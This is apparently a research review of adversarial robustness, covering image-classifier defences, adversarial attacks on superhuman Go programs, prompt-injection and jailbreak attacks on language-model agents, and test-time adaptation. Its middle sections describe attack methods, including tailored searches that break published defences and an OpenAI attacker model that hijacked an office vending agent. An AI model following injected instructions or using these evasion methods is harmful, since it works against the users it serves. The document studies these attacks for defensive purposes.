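*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference whose inventors had claimed they would withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven made the gradient useless to attackers, for instance by processing the image in a way that has no gradient, adding randomness, or passing the image through a very long chain of computations. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Using better estimates of the gradient, Athalye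 and colleagues broke one of the seven defences partially and six completely, reducing the six to between 0% and 9% accuracy. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, retained 47% accuracy.

The inventors could have checked for several warning signs. A multi-step attack should succeed more often than a single-step one, and an attacker who knows the model should succeed more often than one who does not. If there is no limit on how much the attacker can change the input, every attack should succeed. When test results break any of these rules, the attack is probably failing for reasons unrelated to robustness.

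By 2020 nearly all new defences came with results from an attack tailored to them, compared with almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences, most of which had passed such tests, and broke all of them with well-known tools. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

Some researchers had tested their defence with an attack tailored to an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had used an attack that maximised a quantity that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used attacks that were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. They also found that several combinations of a new defence with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They concluded that this testing cannot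 be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

### Standard tests and the cost in clean accuracy

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein partly automated the testing of defended models. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed test with no settings to tune, and ran it on more than 50 models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the defense's inventors had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then ranked models by their results on this test.

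A fixed test lets researchers compare models and catch careless evaluations, but it gives only an upper bound on robustness. According to Talluri, a later attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In 2025 researchers broke a popular family of defences that clean each image with a generative model before classifying it. Earlier tests of these defences had computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled too little of the defences' randomness, much the same mistakes that Athalye and colleagues had described seven years before.

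The leaderboard also does not show how much clean accuracy a developer loses by choosing a robust model over an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table gives averages over the robust models, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Test and limit on the change | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to matched ordinary model | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
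|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

A matched model has the same network architecture but ordinary training. Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 of the 186 robust models and used a related architecture for another 94, so the table has two columns for this gap. Even the exact matches do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because about a quarter of the robust models in the first row had extra training data, and some probably had newer training recipes than the ordinary models beside them. Both differences would make the loss of accuracy from adversarial training look smaller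 than it is. A few robust models beat their match, but by no more than 0.4 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the per-pixel limit has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. This is a large improvement on the 87.3% and 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, especially since AutoAttack is a harder test than the one they used. But the best ordinary model scores 99.5% on clean images, so the robust model makes nearly thirteen times as many errors on them. The record and the newest model that Bunzel found on RobustBench both date from 2024, so better models may exist outside the leaderboard.

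Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all errors are equally bad. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. Few applications face that many attacks, though in some a single successful attack costs far more than an ordinary mistake. (There is also theoretical work suggesting that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable in certain settings.)

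### More data, larger models and more computation

Increasing training data and model size makes vision models somewhat more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as coloured geometric masks, pasted objects and blur. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change, fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

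The attacks' average success rate was around 30%. If the trends continued, halving it would take about 13 times as many parameters or more than 50,000 times as much data. These two estimates are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to have more training data. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more data, which matches what Sarridis and colleagues found for misleading backgrounds.

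Zimmerli and colleagues cite a study that predicts robust accuracy against small changes to CIFAR-10 images will level off near 90%, however far training scales. Part of the remaining error comes from altered images that also fool people, so a perfect score may not be a sensible goal.

Another option is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that this greatly reduced the success of many text attacks on an OpenAI reasoning model, but that even the most reasoning tested lowered the success rate of attacks using altered images only from 46% to 39%.

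McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack if the model misperceives the image. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training. They instructed each version to ignore any text in the image, while an attacker altered the image to make the model repeat an insult written on it. The researchers tracked the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult. After 300 attack steps, the instruction had raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the version with extensive training and from 7.0 to 7.2 for the one with moderate training. It didn't protect the version with no adversarial training. These are averages of only two runs, but a larger reasoning model showed the same pattern, gaining little from longer reasoning until the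 researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Extra computation therefore seems to help a model that already has some robustness much more than one that has none.

### How the tests relate to real attackers

The standard test gives the attacker full knowledge of the model, which makes it stricter than real conditions in one respect. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate when the attacker could use the network itself and 64% accurate when the attacks were built on a separately trained copy.

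In most other respects the test is too lenient. Real attackers have no reason to stay within a limit of 8/255. They can put a sticker on a sign or submit a strange image, which often works just as well. Robustness to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing. Networks that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on images with geometric masks coped with new mask shapes but not new mask colours. Six human volunteers identified more than 93% of masked images at every level of difficulty.

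Invisible changes matter most when a person is looking at the same image as the model. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) that this has become common now that people ask chatbots to check photographs and compare products. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked six commercial and open models, all current in early 2026, whether the events were real. The share of answers calling the event fake was 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest of the six, 67.5% for GPT 5.4, and 100% for a Gemini 3 model.

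A second experiment used portraits of ten celebrities, each altered so that a model would mistake the person for one of the other nine. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84–96% of cases but named the intended celebrity in only 22–54%, so causing any error was evidently easier than causing a chosen one.

Zhang and colleagues had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models, so they used techniques about a decade old to build the changes on public image models and relied on them transferring to the commercial ones. They regard their success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could try many images in private and publish only the ones that worked. Images containing prominent text were harder to disguise and needed changes up to four times as large, presumably because the models could read the text.

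### A superhuman Go program

The board game Go can test whether these weaknesses disappear once systems are good enough at their task, because the best Go programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available one. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, measures how much it searches.

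The attackers could only make legal moves. They trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not inspect it. The first adversary faced KataGo playing without search and learned to trick it into ending the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training used.

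Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which found a deeper weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently because KataGo misjudges whether such groups are safe. It still loses to human amateurs. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

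Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. They also trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

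| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | New, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
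| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on attacks protected KataGo well against those attacks, but none of the three defences withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a human would find them no harder to counter. Training the new adversary in the table took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

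This is strong evidence that high capability alone does not make a system robust, since Go should be an easy case. Attackers have few options on each turn, the game always involves an opponent, and there is no obvious conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit. It is weaker evidence that robustness cannot be achieved. More search lowered the adversaries' win rates, and the nine rounds made the program much harder to beat at 4,096 visits. The researchers could not run many more rounds, because finding each attack took about 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against it. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so later versions may do better.

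Since the type of network has largely been ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports a related weakness in programs trained by self-play on much smaller games, mainly simplified poker. These programs did badly when an adversary removed some of their available moves, and further training did not help. Ordinary opponents cannot remove moves in this way, however.

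In all the KataGo experiments, the adversary could practise against a program that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are looking for a weakness, but did not test this defence. Attackers could then no longer practise against a fixed program, but the program would be learning partly from games they had chosen to play.

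## Attack experiments on language models and agents

The programs that beat KataGo could only make legal moves. People who attack language models have far more freedom, because any text a model reads can affect what it does next.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of text. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, and its input contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools return. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn their meaning in training. Programmers can write ordinary software that never executes the contents of a web page. A language model, however, processes every part of its input with the same computation, so a sentence on a web page can influence its next action in much the same way as a sentence from the user.

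Developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything a tool returns. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Because models learn the ranking in training, it can fail on unfamiliar inputs, like any other learned rule.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes the two main kinds of attack by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants help that the developer has forbidden, so the model can defend itself by refusing. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the agent reads for an innocent user. Refusing would stop the attack but also fail the user, so the agent has to ignore the hidden instructions and still use the rest of the material. A good test therefore measures both the attack success rate and the share of users' tasks completed. OpenAI also tests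 direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, for instance to extract a PIN that the model is supposed to keep secret.

### Twelve defences against tailored attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published language model defences, each with a method chosen and tuned to defeat it. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier tested defences for image classifiers in the same way.

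The experiments used four types of attack. Gradient-based attacks estimate which changes to the text would bring the model closer to the attacker's goal. They are unreliable because text can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeed. Search-based attacks keep a pool of candidates and use a language model to vary the best ones. Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

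| Defence | How it works | Threat tested | Success of the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | Every case tested |
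| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate classifier | Injection | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different task and compares its actions | Injection | 95% |

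The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they contrast more clearly with results on fixed tests. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against Meta SecAlign. MELON was designed partly on the assumption that the attacker wouldn't know about the second run, but search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge.

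A fixed test set contains attacks that worked on earlier models, and designers have usually trained or tuned their defences on similar ones. A low attack success rate on the set therefore shows mainly that a defence handles known attacks. In ordinary machine learning, a model that has learned only the common cases is still useful, but an attacker will look for attacks the set left out. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

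Their experiments tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort a typical attacker would need. They allowed large amounts of computation, and their automated search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not have. They still recommend filters as a partial measure because filters stop unsophisticated attacks. People remained the most effective attackers. On a selected subset of cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

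The three defences based on training all used attacks prepared in advance. For image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues got better results by computing new attacks as the model changed during training.

### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI has applied that idea to language models on a very large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company trained to find attacks and then used in training its production models.

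Each round of training starts with an ordinary agent task, such as researching a question online or fixing some code. The training system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result or an email body, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as extracting simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on a defending model, and revises it based on the results before submitting a final version. Automated checks reject attacks that alter anything a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. The system then updates both models, so each trains against an improving opponent.

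GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks when it had only one defender, while a varied group encouraged it to look for each defender's weaknesses. In smaller controlled experiments, defenders became more robust when the attacker also learned than when it stayed fixed. The full run used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating the scenarios of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors in 13%. Some of this lead comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test its drafts first. Wallace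 and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

GPT-Red had far more training than the automated search that people outperformed, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier one. The measures probably differ as well. Nasr and colleagues counted a case as a human success if anyone in the competition succeeded, while the comparison with GPT-Red appears to use the humans' average success rate.

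GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside simulations. After practising on a simulated copy, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

Later models resist these attacks much better. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell with each successive model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also withstood every human-written attack in the competition's dataset. Against direct attacks in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, the share resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9%. OpenAI found no loss of general capability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, though it ran these checks itself.

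Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and scenarios they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. They chose especially strong attacks for some tests, and grading errors account for part of the shortfall. These results are still better evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the near-perfect scores on familiar ones, and they suggest that the training only partly carries over to new attacks.

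The improvement carried over even less to jailbreaks, which GPT-Red had less training in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in safety tests GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did about as well against jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. The next generation did better after further training. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

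### Single and repeated attempts

OpenAI's headline figures for prompt injection are averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower indirect rates, 3.32% and 2.94%, so the most capable of the three was not the most robust to indirect attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of 0.01% for direct attacks on the newer model and 0.21% for indirect ones, the latter about 18 times lower than Sol's. However, GPT-Red's methods produced both the test and much of the model's defensive training, so an attacker developed in another way might succeed more often.

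The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's models with prompt injections in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that single attempts succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against the later Claude Mythos Preview.

An attacker who can try again may find even a low rate useful. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

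$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 200 attempts all fail with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. At GPT-6 Astra's average rate for indirect attacks, that chance would be 34%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, at least one success in 200 attempts would be almost certain, and about 18 attempts would give an even chance.

Real attack attempts are not independent, and this can help either the attacker or the defender. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others. In that case, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would still be only 1%. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show some of this effect. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, single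 attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached that level by the eighth attempt. Similarly, a rate of 0.1% would compound to nearly 10% over 100 independent attempts, but for Claude Mythos Preview it reportedly stayed near zero.

On the other hand, attackers learn from failure. Wallace and colleagues gave one attacking model a fixed number of tries and found that it succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each try than when it had to start over. An attacker can also concentrate on the weakest scenario, or find one working attack in private and send it to thousands of users. An injection that an agent saves to memory may have another chance to work whenever the agent retrieves it. Defenders can respond too, by blocking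 an account that keeps trying or by fixing a weakness after the first success. The formula therefore shows that low success rates can add up, but it can't give the risk for any particular system.

A more direct approach is to measure success over a series of attempts. In multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra as successful only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attacks.

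### Why a larger set of attacks can give a weaker defence

Zorz (November 2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on a study by He and colleagues in which agents retrained on more prompt injections were easier to hijack than agents trained on fewer. This comparison does not include untrained agents.

He and colleagues ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models in 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained the models on each collection in two ways. Imitation training taught a model to repeat the actions it took when there was no attack, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without following the injected instructions. They tested the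 trained models on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attack methods. The table gives the number of tasks that the most successful method hijacked. Its last column is for attacks collected by PIPETTE, the researchers' own system.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
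| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Both involved Llama, for which PISmith had collected only 7% more attacks than RL-Hammer. Even the largest gap, 19 tasks against 11, could arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two defences were equally good. Zorz says the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday risk. The results are therefore only weak evidence that collecting more attacks can make a defence worse, but they do show that a much larger collection need not help.

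He and colleagues attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, reusing it earns more reward than looking for another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of rewordings may therefore fix only a few weaknesses.

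To test this, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent and then reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off early at about 0.2, and PISmith stopped improving after the first stages. PIPETTE, which gives its attacker an extra reward for new strategies, reached about 0.6.

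PIPETTE's collections were the largest, and training on them gave the strongest defence in every row of the table. Training on many attacks therefore does no harm if the attacks are varied. This fits OpenAI's experience with a single defender and the results for image classifiers trained only on one-step attacks.

The study also found that imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks made the Llama model less useful when it was not under attack. The share of tasks it completed fell from 40% to about 16%, probably because it had learned to stop whenever a document contained anything like an instruction. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this drop by also rewarding the individual steps that serve the user's request, and the Llama model trained this way completed 41%.

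With the full method in place, attackers that could revise an injection about 250 times hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on any of the three models tested. But those attackers used a small language model and standard prompts, with no instructions specific to PIPETTE. They hijacked a model trained with Meta SecAlign on only 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search had succeeded against that defence 96% of the time. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, but such a large gap suggests that a stronger attacker would also do better against PIPETTE.

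### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

All of these defences work only if a model recognises or resists the attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which instead limits what an attack can do when the models fail.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program specifying which tools to use and in what order. The other, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Because the first model never receives the documents, nothing in them can add a step to the program. The documents could still corrupt a value, for example by supplying the attacker's address when the user wants to send a file to a colleague. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and checks it against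 security rules before using a tool. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address taken from an untrusted document.

The resulting guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker words the injection or how easily the second model is fooled, but it requires a plan fixed in advance, software that enforces the plan correctly, and rules that cover the harm in question. It doesn't ensure that the extracted information is true. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, an attacker who controls the page can still distort the summary.

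He and colleagues compared CaMeL with other defences on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. The figures are percentages, and all except those in the column for tasks without an attack are averages over five kinds of attack.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 61.9 | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard | 63.9 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
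| Qwen3-4B, CaMeL | 57.7 | 37.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 65.0 | 57.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 40.2 | 33.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PromptGuard | 32.0 | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CaMeL | 41.2 | 28.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.2 | 39.1 | 0.4 |

CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by five to seven percentage points under attack. Without an attack, it reduced the share by four points on one model and did not reduce it on the other. PromptGuard lowered task completion more under attack because it discards the whole document, including the parts the user needs, when it detects an injection. The few successful attacks on CaMeL presumably were not covered by its rules or did not require an unauthorised action.

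PIPETTE tied with CaMeL in one column and did better in all the others. But this is the same kind of fixed test on which Meta SecAlign looked secure, and CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on having seen similar attacks. That is a strong reason to use CaMeL for actions that could do serious damage, even though it leaves a few more tasks unfinished.

The drawback is greater for agents that must decide what to do next from what they read. A user might ask an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, or to follow unfamiliar installation instructions, and no one can write the full plan until the agent has read the email or the instructions. Agents that look for new tools or learn procedures from documents often face this problem. If an agent can also edit the software that enforces CaMeL's rules, the guarantee lasts only until the agent changes that software.

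## Experiments on models that keep learning after release

A model that makes errors on foggy images will keep making them if it never learns again. The natural remedy is to let it keep learning from the new conditions. This is ordinary training if people supply correct labels, but labels are expensive and often arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out who repaid. Much of the research on adaptation therefore tries to do without labels.

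### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation updates a released model on the inputs it receives, without correct answers. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that many later ones build on. It adjusts the model to reduce the entropy of its own predictions:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c) \log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

Here $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the model gives class $c$. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct, and stronger corruption led to higher entropy.

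Tent changes less than 1% of the model's parameters. Many image networks contain layers that normalise each internal feature $x$ by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each batch of images, then moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ one step in the direction that lowers entropy.

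On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, Tent reduced the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone reduced it to 17.3%, so most of the gain did not come from learning from predictions. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 47.4% for the best method that relied on special training. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

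A model can lower its entropy without making fewer mistakes. In the two-cue example, the model is least certain when the cues disagree. It can become more certain by relying even more on the spurious cue, but in deployment that cue is usually wrong when the two disagree.

A model can reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class with full confidence. The network that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* adapted well to moderately noisy images but began to predict one class for everything under the heaviest noise. The gradients rose sharply and then fell almost to zero, leaving little signal to move the model out of this collapsed state. Adaptation also became unstable when corruptions were mixed, batches were small or classes arrived unevenly. According to *ZeroSiam* (2025), collapse is more likely with difficult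 inputs and weaker starting models, which are the cases where adaptation is most needed.

The usual protection is to skip inputs on which the model is very uncertain. Niu and colleagues also restore the original parameters if average entropy becomes suspiciously low. But *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) points out that uncertain inputs are not always harmful, so skipping them can discard useful data.

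### Collapse over long runs

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested whether such protections last. Researchers had usually compared methods on a sequence of 750,000 corrupted images. Press and colleagues built sequences of 7.5 million, in which one type of corruption gradually replaces another while the images stay equally hard for a network that doesn't adapt. They counted a method as collapsed if it did worse than the same network without adaptation.

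They also tested their own deliberately simple method, RDumb. It uses an existing method, ETA, and restores the original parameters every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for some of the methods.

| Method | Standard sequence | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
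| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA (learns from a slowly changing copy of itself) | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive inputs) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with resets) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Six of the seven published methods that update parameters collapsed on at least some of the long sequences. ETA scored better than EATA on the standard sequence, but on the harder long ones it scored close to random guessing among 1,000 classes. EATA was the only one of the seven that did not collapse in these tests, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium sequences, against 42.0% for no adaptation. RDumb was usually the best method, but it scored slightly below the unadapted model for one of nine network types on the hard sequences.

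Much of the field's apparent progress therefore came from tests that ended before the damage appeared. Resets work because ETA reaches its peak accuracy after about 12,500 images and then declines more slowly than it rose, so starting again sacrifices little accuracy. Recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also starts again with every batch, and it never collapsed with this network. These results are good evidence for brief adjustments from a fixed starting point, but they give little support to learning that accumulates. Resets would also handle concept drift poorly, because they restore outdated answers.

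More recent work has found the same problem in methods like CoTTA, where the model being updated (the student) learns from a second copy (the teacher). After each update $n$, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta_n^{\text{teacher}} = \beta \, \theta_{n-1}^{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta) \, \theta_n^{\text{student}}$$

In this formula $\beta$ is a fixed number, usually 0.999. After $n$ updates, the original model's share of the teacher is $\beta^n$. With $\beta = 0.999$, that share is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes.

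Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared a changing teacher with one that never changes. With CoTTA's training objective alone, the changing teacher gave 27.3% accuracy on one pass through a standard set of corruptions but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes, below the unadapted model's 18.0%. The fixed teacher gave 28.8% on one pass and averaged 31.3% over 20. A teacher that changed ten times more slowly beat the fixed one over 20 passes of one test, but fell well below it when the researchers extended the test to 100 passes. Developers who don't know how long a system will run therefore can't rely on a short comparison to choose between teachers.

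### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Correct labels keep a model from training on its own wrong predictions, but it may still fail to keep learning. The best-known problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what a network learned before. This happens because the network uses the same parameters for old and new tasks, and an update computed only from new data can change parameters that the old tasks depend on.

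One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into each update. Another constrains updates, as EATA does with its penalty. The constraint also slows useful learning, which is probably why EATA scored two points below ETA on the standard sequence. The most common practice is to discard the network and train a new one on all the data, which can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

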